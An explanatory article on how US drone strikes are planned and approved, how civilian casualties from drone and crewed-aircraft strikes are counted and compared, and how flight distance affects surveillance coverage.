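# Human intelligence, operators and civilian harm in drone strikes

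## How a remotely piloted strike is decided

A remotely piloted aircraft, or drone, is flown by a crew on the ground, who also fire its weapons. The United States has used armed drones since the early 2000s, both in its wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and against al-Qaeda, the Taliban and allied groups in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, outside any declared theatre of war. Civilians have died in these strikes, although American officials have often described them as surgical. The aircraft can stay over one place for many hours, carries precision-guided weapons, and sends live video to people who can study it. Explanations for the civilian deaths usually start from the distance between the crew and the people on the screen, the quality of informants' information, or the judgement of the crews, analysts and officers who turn information into a decision to fire.

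The phrase "human intelligence" is ambiguous because it fits two of these explanations. Armed forces use it, often shortened to HUMINT, for information that comes from people, including informants, detainees and the security services of partner countries. In everyday speech, and in much of the argument over autonomous weapons, it means the human capacity to understand and judge. Either can be present without the other. A commander may have a detailed report from an informant but never ask how the informant knew, while a careful crew may have no informant at all. "Human-source intelligence" is a clearer name for the information, and "human judgement" for the capacity.

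### The crew and the people who watch with them

The MQ-9 Reaper is a typical American armed drone. Airman Magazine's *Airframe* lists a remote crew of two, a pilot and a sensor operator, who works the cameras. They are usually far from the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* describes one team at a forward airfield that handles take-off and landing, and a crew in the continental United States that controls the rest of the mission by satellite link. The Reaper also carries signals intelligence sensors, according to Air Combat Command's *Fact Sheet Alphabetical List*, so it can collect electronic signals as well as pictures.

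The pilot and the sensor operator are the most visible members of a much larger group. Lewis and Vavrichek (2016), in *Rethinking the Drone War*, describe video feeds that go to a whole team of analysts and operators, often far from the aircraft. Such people do most of the work that leads to a strike, before any crew has a target in view. Ekelhof (2018) spoke with more than fifty military practitioners for *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* and suggests that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, though this is only a rough estimate.

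### From nomination to approval

Suppose analysts in a military campaign suspect a man of making bombs in a walled compound at the edge of a town. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for targeting across the American armed services, his case enters a cycle of six phases. The cycle starts before the man comes under suspicion, when the commander of the joint force (the officer in charge of all the services' units in the campaign) sets objectives and targeting priorities. In the next phase, target development, analysts assemble a file on what he does for the enemy, where he lives and works, and what else stands nearby. One of the force's components, such as its air, land or special operations command, nominates him as a target.

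Staff then vet the file by checking whether the intelligence is correct. Next, they validate it by checking whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire. The order matters because a strike can pass validation based on incorrect intelligence that staff should have rejected during vetting.

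Ekelhof describes the next steps in NATO, whose procedure closely resembles the American one. A working group of staff from several commands reviews the target repeatedly, then presents it to a coordination board, where the commander sits with legal and political advisers and representatives of the components and the member states. The commander approves the target, rejects it or suspends it, for instance because there is too little intelligence. Specialists match a weapon to each approved target and estimate the collateral harm. The commander then gives final approval and assigns the target to a unit. The lawyer advises the commander but does not make the decision.

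For aircraft, the assignment is made in a tasking order. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, detailed planning generally begins 72 hours before the order takes effect, and each order normally covers 24 hours. The order passes authority to engage down to the people who operate the weapon, within its special instructions and the rules of engagement, so the crew in a planned strike has a real but narrow decision to make.

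*Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021), a statistical study of American strikes in Pakistan, simplifies the process to two stages, intelligence and approval. In the intelligence stage, analysts make the case for the target's value, an intelligence officer confirms the location and briefs the commander, and the drone's operators add what they have learned from long observation. In the approval stage, the commander receives the collateral damage estimate and a lawyer's assessment, which includes a limit on the number of civilian deaths the strike may be expected to cause. The commander therefore judges a case that other people have built. Operators can influence that case, but Raman and colleagues maintain that operators protest only when a strike is plainly illegal, and then mostly after the event. They cite one pilot's memoir for this, which is weak evidence about crews in general.

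The White House set additional rules for strikes away from recognised battlefields. Under its *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), the department that nominated a target first determined whether he was a lawful one, and other agencies then reviewed the plan. Officials also needed near certainty that no civilian would be harmed, which was a stricter standard than the law required. The White House (2017) replaced that guidance, and its *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2022) announced further rules.

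### What each kind of intelligence contributes

The file on the bomb-maker may draw on several kinds of evidence. It might have begun with human-source intelligence, such as a neighbour naming the man or a detainee saying who taught him. People can report what no sensor picks up, such as a plan, a rank or a quarrel inside the group. They can also lie, repeat gossip or settle a score, so an officer has to judge the source as well as the report.

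Signals intelligence is information from intercepted communications and from the location of phones and other devices. It might show that the man's phone was in the compound on four nights out of five, or that he discussed a delivery. An intercepted conversation reveals at best what the speaker believes, and a phone's location shows where a person is only if he is carrying it.

Full-motion video is the live picture from the drone's camera. Watchers use it to follow a potential target and to build up a pattern of life, a record of what people in the place normally do, so that an unfamiliar visitor or a night-time journey stands out. The record also shows when children leave for school and when the street is empty. The camera cannot show what is under a roof, and while it follows one car it may miss a family walking towards the junction ahead. It also does not show why people act as they do.

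Analysts combine these sources because each can provide what the others lack. The informant gives them a reason to look for a man, the phone gives his location, and the video shows when he is alone. The strength of the combined evidence depends on how independent the sources are. If operators send the drone to a house because of an informant's tip, and the people watching the video then interpret everything there in light of that tip, the video adds less confirmation than it seems to.

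### Identification, firing and assessment

The manuals divide the execution of a mission, once it is in the air, into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers call this sequence the kill chain. In the bomb-maker's case, planners have already done most of the finding. In the fix step, the crew and analysts use their sensors to confirm his identity and location. This should lead to positive identification, which means the required degree of certainty that the target is a lawful military one.

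The U.S. Air Force's listed methods of positive identification include visual recognition, electronic detection and systems that distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Several work much better for identifying a radar or a fighter jet than a man in ordinary clothes. Lewis and Vavrichek point out that irregular fighters wear no uniform, carry no standard equipment and often live in places where many civilians own guns, so camera footage shows little that could identify them. Allies have also differed over when identification should take place. NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) records a reservation by Italy, which held that forces obtain positive identification during the execution phase only when they attack at short notice.

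From then on the crew tracks the man. If they lose him, they will probably have to locate and identify him again, since a person seen leaving a covered market may not be the man they saw enter. Staff confirm that the attack still complies with the law, the rules of engagement and any restrictions on the area, and the officer with authority orders it. Checks on the man's identity continue during the engagement. If the missile is laser-guided, the pilot fires it and the sensor operator keeps the laser on the aim point until impact.

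Assessment begins immediately after the strike, usually with the same camera. The first look shows whether the missile hit and roughly what it damaged. In the fuller assessment that follows, staff are supposed to examine collateral harm and apply what they learn to later operations. Someone on the ground can count and identify the dead, but the crew sees bodies or rubble from the air, and whether it judges the dead to be civilians depends largely on what it already believed about them.

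### Planned strikes and strikes at short notice

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, in which staff know of a target early enough to include it in a tasking order. Dynamic targeting is used when a target is identified too late for that, or when its circumstances change after the order has gone out. The difference is timing, so either process can apply to a building or a moving convoy.

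Under Air Force doctrine, the steps are the same in substance for planned and short-notice strikes, but a short-notice strike may have to go through all of them within minutes, so staff carry them out side by side. An armed drone makes it easier to work this fast. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that when the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, finding and fixing may happen almost together, with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". One aircraft can then do everything from the first sighting to the first damage check. This is the drone's main military attraction, but it also means that fewer people may review a suspicion, and fewer separate sources may support it, before a missile is fired.

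Milburn, a former American officer with 31 years' service, argues in *Drone Strikes Gone Wrong* (2021) that deliberate strikes harm civilians relatively rarely and that the danger lies in dynamic ones. He bases this on experience and gives no counts, but it is what one would expect, since dynamic strikes are checked less. His main example is the strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, days after a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport. Reaper crews were looking for a white sedan that might carry another bomb. They followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours and watched men load it with bundles they thought looked like explosives. The bundles were water, and the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

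Eight hours is a long time in dynamic targeting, and Milburn complains that nobody seems to have used it to test the story against another source. He was writing before the military investigation had reported, relying on press accounts and the commanding general's own statement, so he could not be certain. If he is right, haste explains only part of the error, because the strike cell had time and spent it watching one car through one kind of sensor.

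### Named people and signature strikes

The attackers knew the bomb-maker's name and had a file. In a signature strike, the attackers do not know who the people are, but take their behaviour as a sign that they are fighters. The White House made a related distinction in its 2013 guidance, with separate provisions for identified "high-value" terrorists and other lawful terrorist targets. Strikes on the second group were not necessarily all signature strikes.

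Raman and colleagues date the looser use of such strikes to the early years of the drone campaign, when the appearance of terrorist activity could be enough for an attack. Their example is young men doing jumping jacks at what looked like a training camp. Critics objected that the attackers relied on little more than a pattern of life. Soldiers in conventional battles constantly kill enemies whose names they do not know, but they usually have a uniform, a tank or incoming fire to go by. Behaviour is a far weaker sign that someone is an enemy when it is seen from several thousand metres up, in a region where armed men gather for weddings, funerals and tribal meetings.

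A strike on a named person can go wrong because he should never have been on the target list, or because the man being watched is someone else. A signature strike does not require identifying anyone by name, but it depends entirely on inferring from people's behavior that they are militants. If that inference is wrong, everyone in the group may be targeted by mistake.

### Misidentification and collateral harm

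These strikes harm civilians either through misidentification, when the attackers mistake civilians for fighters, or through collateral harm, when the attackers identify the target correctly but also harm civilians nearby. Milburn divides collateral harm into cases where nobody saw the civilians or they arrived after the last check, and cases where the commander knew they were there and judged the target important enough to justify the strike.

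Lewis and Vavrichek report that misidentification led to most civilian casualty incidents in Afghanistan, meaning engagements in which at least one civilian was killed or injured. The finding covers many kinds of military operation, so it cannot be assumed to hold for drone strikes. They attribute the mistakes to misreading actions or objects and to guilt by association, in which anyone near a presumed fighter is assumed to be a fighter too. Soldiers shot farmers digging drainage ditches because they seemed to be burying bombs, and mistook farm tools for weapons. Both kinds of error occurred in Uruzgan province in 2010, when a Predator crew misread the movements of two civilian vehicles as hostile and extended that judgement to a third that joined them. A helicopter then attacked all three, causing dozens of civilian casualties.

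A more accurate missile reduces collateral harm because it lands closer to the aim point and so permits a smaller warhead, but it can't correct a wrong aim point. Suppose that out of 100 strikes, 10 hit civilians whom the crew took for fighters, and 20 of the other 90 also kill bystanders, so that 30 strikes kill civilians. A missile that spared every bystander could only reduce the 30 to 10. When the target himself is misidentified, a smaller blast might still spare his neighbours, which would have mattered a good deal in the Kabul courtyard, but the more accurate missile would kill him more reliably. Lewis and Vavrichek accordingly argue that low civilian harm depends on the whole process, from training and planning to learning from past incidents, and that advocates of drones have confused a platform's precision with low civilian harm.

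Misidentification also tends to go undetected. In July 2008 American aircraft bombed a group on its way to a wedding in Deh Bala, in eastern Afghanistan, and a military spokesman denied that any civilians had died. The attackers believed they had killed combatants, so their assessment recorded no civilian deaths until local people found and identified the bodies. A later American inquiry confirmed dozens of civilian casualties. An air force that relies on video for its assessments will repeat the original mistake in its records unless someone outside the strike cell supplies other evidence.

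### The legal minimum

The law of armed conflict permits some civilian deaths and forbids others. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only fighters, military objects, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the hostilities. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the person counts as one. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of feasible precautions requires planners to do what they practically can to verify the target, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

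The main legal text is the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts, as customary law, a duty to take feasible precautions in verifying targets. The protocol also requires that a person be considered a civilian if their status is in doubt. Lewis and Vavrichek apply this rule after a strike as well, saying that an unidentified body near a known target should be recorded as a civilian's.

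Proportionality governs collateral harm, while distinction, verification and the rule on doubt bear on misidentification. None of these rules sets a numerical threshold, and nobody has settled how sure "reasonably certain" has to be. Lawyers ask whether the decision was reasonable and honest given the information available at the time, so a mistaken strike is not automatically unlawful. In the American intelligence services' official scale, "likely" starts at 55 per cent, but a commander who hears the word may assume a much higher probability.

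### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate autonomy classify weapons by what a person does at the moment of attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person has approved that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is supervising in a way that allows them to intervene once the weapon is active. An autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human action after activation, may fall into either of the last two categories. Defensive guns such as the Phalanx, which ships carry against incoming missiles, can already search, track and fire on their own, and a sailor who watches one and can switch it off is on the loop.

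Milburn describes manned aircraft as "placing a human in the loop", meaning a pilot who can look at the target directly. By the standard definition, though, every strike described above had a human in the loop, including the one in Kabul, where several people watched the car for hours and approved the attack.

Ekelhof argues that the debate over autonomous weapons focuses too much on the weapon itself, which is used only in the execution phase, after people have selected the target in earlier phases. Her point also applies to the three labels, which describe control at the moment of attack and leave out how the target was chosen. Software that recognises objects in video or sorts intelligence reports could shape those earlier choices even in a system where a person approves every shot.

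## Counting civilian harm and comparing drones with crewed aircraft

A person approved every strike described so far, yet several killed civilians. Finding out how often this happens, and whether it happens more with drones than with crewed aircraft, requires counting the dead and deciding which of them were civilians. Governments, journalists and research groups have all tried to do this, but some had far better access to the strike sites than others.

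### Who keeps the records

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British media organisation, and New America, an American think tank, both kept running records of the American campaign in Pakistan. Lewis and Vavrichek explain that both work mainly from news reports and publish a range where the reports disagree. For example, the Bureau recorded one to three civilian casualties when four missiles hit a vehicle near Datta Khel in August 2012. New America draws on the international news agencies and a list of Pakistani, Middle Eastern and Western outlets that it trusts. The Bureau also uses leaked documents, court papers and its own field investigations, so it should miss fewer of the deaths that newspapers didn't report.

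Airwars, another independent group, tracks the air campaign that an American-led coalition began against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria in August 2014. Crewed aircraft dropped most of the bombs, so its figures appear in comparisons with drones. By mid-2016 it listed 1,422 civilian deaths, while the American military had acknowledged 41. Barela and Plaw, writing in E-International Relations in 2016, attributed part of the gap to delay, because the military was still examining allegations. It had just reopened the case of a 2015 strike near Mosul after reporters found evidence of 11 civilian casualties.

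The American government has strike video and intelligence that outsiders lack, but for years it published no totals for its drone campaigns, and officials made only general statements. John Brennan, then a White House adviser, said in June 2011 that there had not been "a single collateral death" in recent months, and in 2013 the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee put yearly civilian deaths in single digits. In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence reported 473 strikes and between 64 and 116 civilian deaths outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015. For roughly the same strikes, the Long War Journal, a third outside tracker, counted 212 civilian deaths and the Bureau at least 325. The government gave no breakdown by year or country and no details of individual strikes, so outsiders could not tell which deaths were in dispute.

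### Why the totals differ

Limited access explains some of the disagreement between counts. Most of the strikes in Pakistan hit tribal areas closed to outside reporters, who had to piece events together from residents and officials with their own reasons to distort their accounts. The resulting counts can be too high or too low. Lewis and Vavrichek found that press reports from Afghanistan sometimes inflated the toll of highly publicised attacks, whereas a strike on a remote house may never have been reported. The Pakistani government told a United Nations investigator that it had confirmed at least 400 civilian deaths and considered another 200 probable, and warned that even these figures were likely to be too low.

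Armed forces also have trouble getting access to strike sites. In May 2009 American aircraft bombed compounds in Farah province, in western Afghanistan, during a battle with the Taliban. Marines inspected the strikes that landed near them but stayed away from the compounds, fearing for their safety. When reports of civilian deaths spread, the commander of the international force said that insurgents claimed civilian casualties at every event, and the head of the Marine Corps suggested that the Taliban had killed the families with grenades and rifles. An American investigation soon confirmed that the airstrikes had caused dozens of civilian casualties. In the Pakistani tribal areas, no marines were present to inspect strike sites.

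Even with perfect access, a recorder has to decide what to do with a body that nobody can identify. The Bureau sorts the dead into civilians and militants, while New America has a third category, "unknown". Lewis and Vavrichek add New America's unknowns to its civilians, by the legal rule that a person of doubtful status counts as a civilian. The effect on the minimum figures for Pakistan is large:

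| Pakistan, 2004–13 | Bureau | New America, confirmed civilians | New America, unknowns added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 383 | 370 | 370 |
| Civilians killed | 416 | 258 | 456 |
| Strikes that killed civilians | 75 | 32 | 75 |
| Share of all strikes | 20% | 9% | 20% |

The last two columns cover the same strikes and differ only in how 198 of the dead are classified. That difference raises the share of strikes that killed civilians from one in eleven to one in five. Classification can also reverse a trend. In July 2012 CNN used New America's count of confirmed civilians to report that the civilian death rate had fallen to about zero, but with the unknowns included, the rate was higher than in the two years before.

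Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones* objects to using the legal presumption, a rule for how attackers should behave before a strike, as evidence of who the dead were. It is very unlikely that all 198 were civilians. The critique also notes that Lewis erred in the other direction by using the trackers' minimum estimates throughout, when the true number is probably somewhat higher. It is safer to treat 258 and 456 as two readings of incomplete evidence than to choose one.

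The American government may have used the opposite default. In 2012 the New York Times reported that officials counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence cleared him after his death. If so, an unidentified man killed in a car would be a militant in the official record, an unknown in New America's and a civilian in Lewis's. According to Just Security, the White House eventually disavowed the report. The 2016 release listed three criteria for deciding a person's status: belonging to a party fighting the United States, taking a direct part in hostilities, or being otherwise targetable in national self-defence. Barela and Plaw object that the release left the first and third undefined, so outsiders could not tell how officials would class an unidentified man. Signature strikes make the problem worse because the attackers have already judged the people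 they kill to be fighters.

### Ten times the rate in Afghanistan

Larry Lewis, who co-wrote *Rethinking the Drone War*, avoided most of these difficulties when he compared drones with crewed aircraft for an analysis division of the American Joint Staff. He had access to classified data on air operations in Afghanistan, where ground troops and formal investigations had established more of the facts. His study covered mid-2010 to mid-2011 and remains secret except for a 2013 summary. The blog Geographical Imaginations reproduced the summary's main paragraph. The study found that drone strikes were "an order of magnitude more likely to result in civilian casualties per engagement", or about ten times as likely. Casualties per incident were about the same for both kinds of aircraft.

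The Guardian reported this as drones having caused ten times more civilian casualties than crewed fighters, which is a different claim. In a reply that appears in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, Lewis told the blog's author that an engagement is a use of force against a target and an incident is an engagement that causes civilian casualties.

The total number of casualties measures the civilian harm from an air war, but somebody deciding which aircraft to send on the next mission needs the rate of harm per engagement. Suppose crewed aircraft carry out 1,000 engagements and drones carry out 100, and that 10 engagements of each kind harm civilians, with three casualties each time. Each kind of aircraft has caused 30 casualties, but the incident rate is 1 per cent for crewed aircraft and 10 per cent for drones, so a drone engagement is ten times as likely to harm civilians.

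The real proportions in Afghanistan were even more lopsided, with drones accounting for only about 5 or 6 per cent of all weapon releases in the period. Their share of engagements may have been different, because one engagement can involve several weapons. If it was similar, a tenfold rate would make drones responsible for roughly a third to two-fifths of the incidents, which is far more than their share of engagements but still less than crewed aircraft caused. Lewis warned that his result did not mean drones had caused more casualties overall.

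In a later paper for CNA (2018), an American research organisation, he blamed a complex command structure and poor exchange of information between the many people involved in a drone strike, not the aircraft. He added that good cameras and precise missiles had "lulled operational forces into adopting inadequate targeting procedures". Commanders who believe that the weapon keeps civilians safe have less reason to check for civilians themselves.

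Lewis and Vavrichek give further causes from reconstructions of individual incidents. Operators and analysts had too little training in telling civilians from fighters, and in some cases one person did not pass on a fact that would have stopped the attack. Crews also lost sight of the area around the target. Small warheads, meant to protect bystanders, sometimes failed to kill the target at the first attempt. The crew then fired again, often after people had come to help the wounded, so a warhead that seems safer for a single shot can be less safe over the whole attack.

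Lewis told the blog that he would not necessarily expect the tenfold figure to hold at other times or in other places, but he did expect the risk factors to persist unless somebody dealt with them. Because the data are secret, outsiders cannot check whether the drones and crewed aircraft were flying comparable missions. A jet helping soldiers under fire faces a different problem from a drone following a suspect through a village. The comparison also depends on how the study counted attacks in which one aircraft watched and another fired. In the Uruzgan attack of 2010, a helicopter fired on people whom a drone crew had mistaken for fighters, so a count by firing platform would attribute those deaths to crewed aircraft.

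### A similar result in Yemen, with one large error

Lewis and Vavrichek repeated the comparison with the Bureau's data for Yemen. Of 176 American operations up to August 2014, the Bureau could confirm 69 as drone strikes. The other 107 might have involved crewed aircraft, ground troops or unidentified drones. Civilians died in 27.5 per cent of the confirmed drone strikes and 7.5 per cent of the other operations, and the confirmed drone strikes accounted for 124 of the 152 civilian deaths.

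Those 124 deaths must include a 2009 incident in which 44 civilians died, because the other operations killed only 28. The incident looks like an attack that Barela and Plaw describe from the same year, when a ship, not a drone, fired cruise missiles carrying cluster munitions at suspected al-Qaeda fighters in Yemen and killed as many as 41 civilians. If the incident is counted with the other operations instead, the drones' share of the deaths falls from 82 to 53 per cent, and their average toll per incident drops to about four, against eight for the rest. The difference in frequency remains, at about 26 per cent against 8.

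The result is still in the same direction as the Afghan one, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A reporter who can get close enough to a strike to establish that a drone carried it out is also more likely to find civilian dead, so some of the gap may reflect better reporting of strikes confirmed as drone strikes. Lewis and Vavrichek seem right to call the finding tentative.

### Zenko and Wolf's claim of 35 times

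In April 2016 President Obama said he was certain that drone operations caused civilian casualties at a far lower rate than conventional war. Zenko and Wolf disputed this later that month in *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, though they acknowledged that no data source was wholly reliable. Their full article in Foreign Policy concluded that drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia killed 35 times more civilians than crewed airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Duck of Minerva (2016) welcomed the article as a corrective to official claims.

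Barela and Plaw criticize the calculation in a reply in E-International Relations. The most serious fault is that Zenko and Wolf counted strikes for drones but bombs and missiles for crewed aircraft. Airwars listed 44,402 bombs and missiles in 12,896 coalition strikes, or about 3.4 per strike, so the mismatch made crewed aircraft look more than three times safer than a like-for-like count would have. Zenko and Wolf also averaged Airwars' 1,118 deaths with the 35 that the Pentagon had then acknowledged, which cut the crewed toll nearly in half. They made no such reduction for the drone campaigns, presumably because the government had not yet published a figure for them.

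The size of this effect can be calculated for Iraq and Syria alone. Zenko and Wolf's method gives one civilian death for every 72 munitions used by crewed aircraft there, compared with one for every 1.6 drone strikes, a 45-fold difference. Using Airwars' own count of deaths changes the crewed figure to one for every 37 munitions, and converting munitions to strikes makes it roughly one for every 11 strikes. The difference is then about sevenfold, which is still large, but these two changes remove most of the original gap before considering whether the wars were comparable.

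The campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia were not very similar to the one against Islamic State. In those three countries the targets lived among civilians, away from any front line, whereas Islamic State held territory and massed its forces to defend it, at least some of the time. The campaigns also don't cleanly separate drones from crewed aircraft. Drones carried out about 95 per cent of the strikes in the three countries, and crewed aircraft released about 93 per cent of the weapons used against Islamic State, but the remainder can matter a great deal when a single cruise-missile attack kills dozens of people.

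The periods differed as well. Zenko and Wolf set about seven years of drone strikes against less than two years of bombing in Iraq and Syria. Barela and Plaw repeated the comparison for 2014 to June 2016 and got the opposite result, with 0.067 civilian deaths per strike in the drone campaigns and 0.099 in Iraq and Syria. The second rate is about half as high again as the first. (They write 33 per cent higher, but that is how far the drone rate lies below the other.)

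Barela and Plaw's own result is fragile because the drone rate rests on fewer than nine deaths in 130 strikes, and that death toll is an average of three trackers' minimum counts. Four or five more deaths, which one bad strike can easily cause, would have erased the difference. The drone figures also cover all of 2014, although the campaign in Iraq and Syria began only in August. The comparison does show that the ranking depends on the years chosen, and Barela and Plaw reasonably conclude that the data are too poor for either side to claim victory.

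Some newer records still combine drone strikes with strikes by crewed aircraft, so they can't be used to compare the two. *Hidden Costs of Precision*, a 2026 article from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, reports that the United States had acknowledged 46 "drone or air strikes" in Somalia so far that year. For Yemen, *Trump Continues Yemen Drone War With Virtually No Media Attention* cites a Yemen Data Project count of 21 reported American drone strikes between January 2025 and March 2026. The count comes from open sources, and reports of some strikes did not identify the dead. There are too few strikes, and too much uncertainty about the victims, to calculate a reliable rate of civilian harm.

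### The case for the drone

People who consider drones more discriminating than crewed aircraft usually start with the drone's capabilities. Small Wars Journal's *RPA Ethics* cites the crew's ability to watch for hours and wait until civilians have left, and the possibility of steering a missile away in flight if someone walks into the blast area. A pilot in a fast jet has much less time over the target. In Barela and Plaw's example, a drone crew followed Mullah Mansour, the leader of the Afghan Taliban, in May 2016 until his car was alone on a highway in Pakistan, short of the crowded city it was heading for.

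The alternative to a drone strike may also be cruder than a well-planned attack by a crewed jet. Daniel Byman argues in Brookings' *Why Drones Work* (2013) that drones destroyed much of al-Qaeda's leadership with fewer civilian casualties than many other methods would have caused. The cruise missiles of 2009 lend his argument some support, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe the ground invasion or bombing raid that did not take place.

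Barela and Plaw also cite the Bureau's figures for American strikes in Afghanistan in 2015. Drones carried out 91 of 135 strikes but caused only 14 of at least 60 civilian deaths. These totals appear to contradict Lewis's finding, but they depend heavily on one attack, in which a crewed AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz and killed 42 people. Without that attack, crewed aircraft would have caused about 4 deaths in 43 strikes, compared with 14 in 91 for drones, and drones would have the worse record. The hospital deaths belong in a history of the war, but a ranking that one event can reverse is of little use for predicting the harm from future strikes.

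The strongest evidence that a drone campaign can spare civilians comes from the change over time. In Barela and Plaw's averages for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, minimum civilian deaths per strike fell from 1.7 in 2009 to 0.36 in 2010 and, after some ups and downs, to about 0.04 in the first half of 2016. The 2009 figure is probably too high because it seems to include the cruise-missile attack, but without those deaths it would still be around one per strike. Since the crews flew broadly the same aircraft throughout, most of the improvement must have come from the choice of targets, the rules and how people applied them, unless reporting got worse. Raman and colleagues tested statistically whether stricter approval rules played a part in Pakistan. If the same aircraft can have such different records a few years apart, an average for "drones" hides more than it explains. This supports Lewis's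 view as much as it supports the drone's defenders.

A lower rate of civilian deaths per strike does not guarantee fewer deaths overall. According to the Bureau, strikes in Pakistan killed more than three civilians each under President Bush and fewer than one each under Obama. But Bush ordered fewer than 50 drone strikes in all, and Obama ordered more than 400 in his first four years. On those figures, roughly 150 of the 416 civilian deaths the Bureau counted in Pakistan up to 2013 occurred under Bush and about 260 under Obama. In a 2014 essay on Israel's war in Gaza, discussed in Geographical Imaginations, Ann Rogers argues that drones harm civilians in this way because they seem accurate and put no pilot at risk, so governments use them more often and against more people. Rates per strike cannot settle that argument, because it concerns strikes that a government without drones might never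 have ordered.

### Harm that casualty counts leave out

All these comparisons count the people a strike killed or injured, and several count only the dead, because injuries are harder to establish. They leave out people who survive unhurt but leave their homes. *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records* (Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues, 2025) measured this displacement in Yemen, using a telephone company's records of each call and text. The data included more than 12 billion records from about 6 million subscribers, covering January 2010 to October 2012. Each record shows which mobile phone tower handled the call, and so roughly where the caller was.

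The researchers identified 108 American strikes in the period and excluded 34 in areas without mobile coverage. For each of the other 74, they compared the daily movements of everyone who had made a call within 15 miles at the time with a baseline two days before the strike. The method works if residents' movements did not prompt the strikes and no other event caused both. Movement showed no unusual trend beforehand, and the strikes did not coincide with al-Qaeda attacks or known American ground operations.

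On the day of a strike, people travelled an average of 6.5 kilometres, or 24 per cent, further than usual. About 4,500 subscribers, or 5 per cent of those exposed, left the area for at least 24 hours. Half returned within five days, but more than 1,000 were still away after a month. Nearly all went to government-held territory, so few are likely to have been al-Qaeda fighters. The true number of displaced people was probably higher, since the records miss children and others without their own phone.

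About 90 per cent of these strikes had no reported civilian casualties. One of them hit a mountain near the town of Ja'ar just after midnight on 18 March 2012, killing 18 al-Qaeda fighters and, as far as the Bureau could tell, no civilians. One in twenty civilians nearby had left within a day, according to the researchers' account for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, but a casualty database would not record that displacement. Civilian deaths made displacement worse. Thirty days after a strike that killed ten civilians, about 41 more subscribers were away from home than after a strike that killed none.

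The researchers suggest that people fled because they feared another strike from an aircraft they could not see, though phone records cannot show motives. Drones may also not have carried out all 74 strikes. The researchers took their list from the Bureau and New America, and by August 2014 the Bureau had confirmed only 69 drone strikes in the whole Yemen campaign.

Bertolotti and colleagues also looked at five other violent events in Yemen, namely a factory explosion, three bombings and a gun attack on a police academy. These displaced 1.7 per cent of the people nearby on average, and nobody stayed away for more than a month. The drone strikes were clearly more disruptive. But none of the five events was an attack by a crewed aircraft, so a jet dropping a larger bomb on the same mountain might have driven out as many people or more.

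## Distance between operator and target

An American crew flying a Reaper over Yemen from a base in the United States is more than 10,000 kilometres from the people on its screen. The aircraft is only a few kilometres from them, its airfield may be several hundred kilometres away, and the nearest friendly soldier may be in another country. These other distances can matter as much as the crew's or more, although people who blame civilian deaths on distance usually mean the distance to the crew.

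Distance can affect a strike in at least five ways. A long flight from the airfield leaves the aircraft less time to watch its target. A crew far from the war may have little contact with people who know the area. The satellite link delays both the picture and the crew's commands. The crew sees the place only through a camera with a narrow view. If there are no friendly forces in the area, nobody can question the neighbours before a strike or examine the site afterwards. Moving the crew to a base near the target would reduce the signal delay and perhaps the crew's isolation, but it would not shorten the aircraft's flight, widen the camera's view or put friendly forces on the ground.

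### Flight time and coverage

Suppose a drone can fly for 20 hours and then needs 4 hours on the ground before its next flight. From an airfield one hour away, it spends 2 hours travelling and 18 hours over the target, and a second drone can cover the other 6 hours of the day. From an airfield five hours away, the same drone has only 10 hours over the target. Two drones can cover only 20 hours a day from there, so a constant watch takes three.

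More generally, if a drone can fly for *E* hours, needs *G* hours on the ground and takes *t* hours to reach the target, it has *E* − 2*t* hours there in every cycle of *E* + *G* hours. A constant watch therefore takes (*E* + *G*) ÷ (*E* − 2*t*) drones, rounded up. With *E* = 20 and *G* = 4, the results are:

| Flight time each way | Hours over the target | Share of the day one drone covers | Drones for a constant watch |
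|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18 | 75% | 2 |
| 2.5 hours | 15 | 63% | 2 |
| 5 hours | 10 | 42% | 3 |
| 7 hours | 6 | 25% | 4 |

These are minimums because they don't allow for bad weather or breakdowns. The effect of distance is clearer for a whole fleet. If six drones take off four hours apart, a commander can always keep at least four over their targets from the airfield one hour away, but only two from the airfield five hours away. If both of those watch the same man before a strike, none are left to watch anyone else.

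Gaps in coverage can put civilians at risk even when the crew finds the target again. If a drone watching a bomb-maker's compound leaves at midnight and its replacement arrives at four, his sister and her children may have come to stay unseen, and the man who drives off at dawn may be his brother-in-law. The new watchers have to identify everyone again, and their count of the people indoors is out of date.

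All of this applies wherever the crew sits. A crewed aircraft has to make the same journey and often has to turn back sooner because its pilots tire.

### The Pentagon's study of Yemen and Somalia

The most detailed evidence on flight distance comes from a classified study that a Pentagon task force circulated in 2013. The Intercept's *Firing Blind* is based on leaked documents from that study. The task force examined how Joint Special Operations Command, the American headquarters for special forces' counterterrorism missions, tracked its targets in Yemen and Somalia between January 2011 and the summer of 2012.

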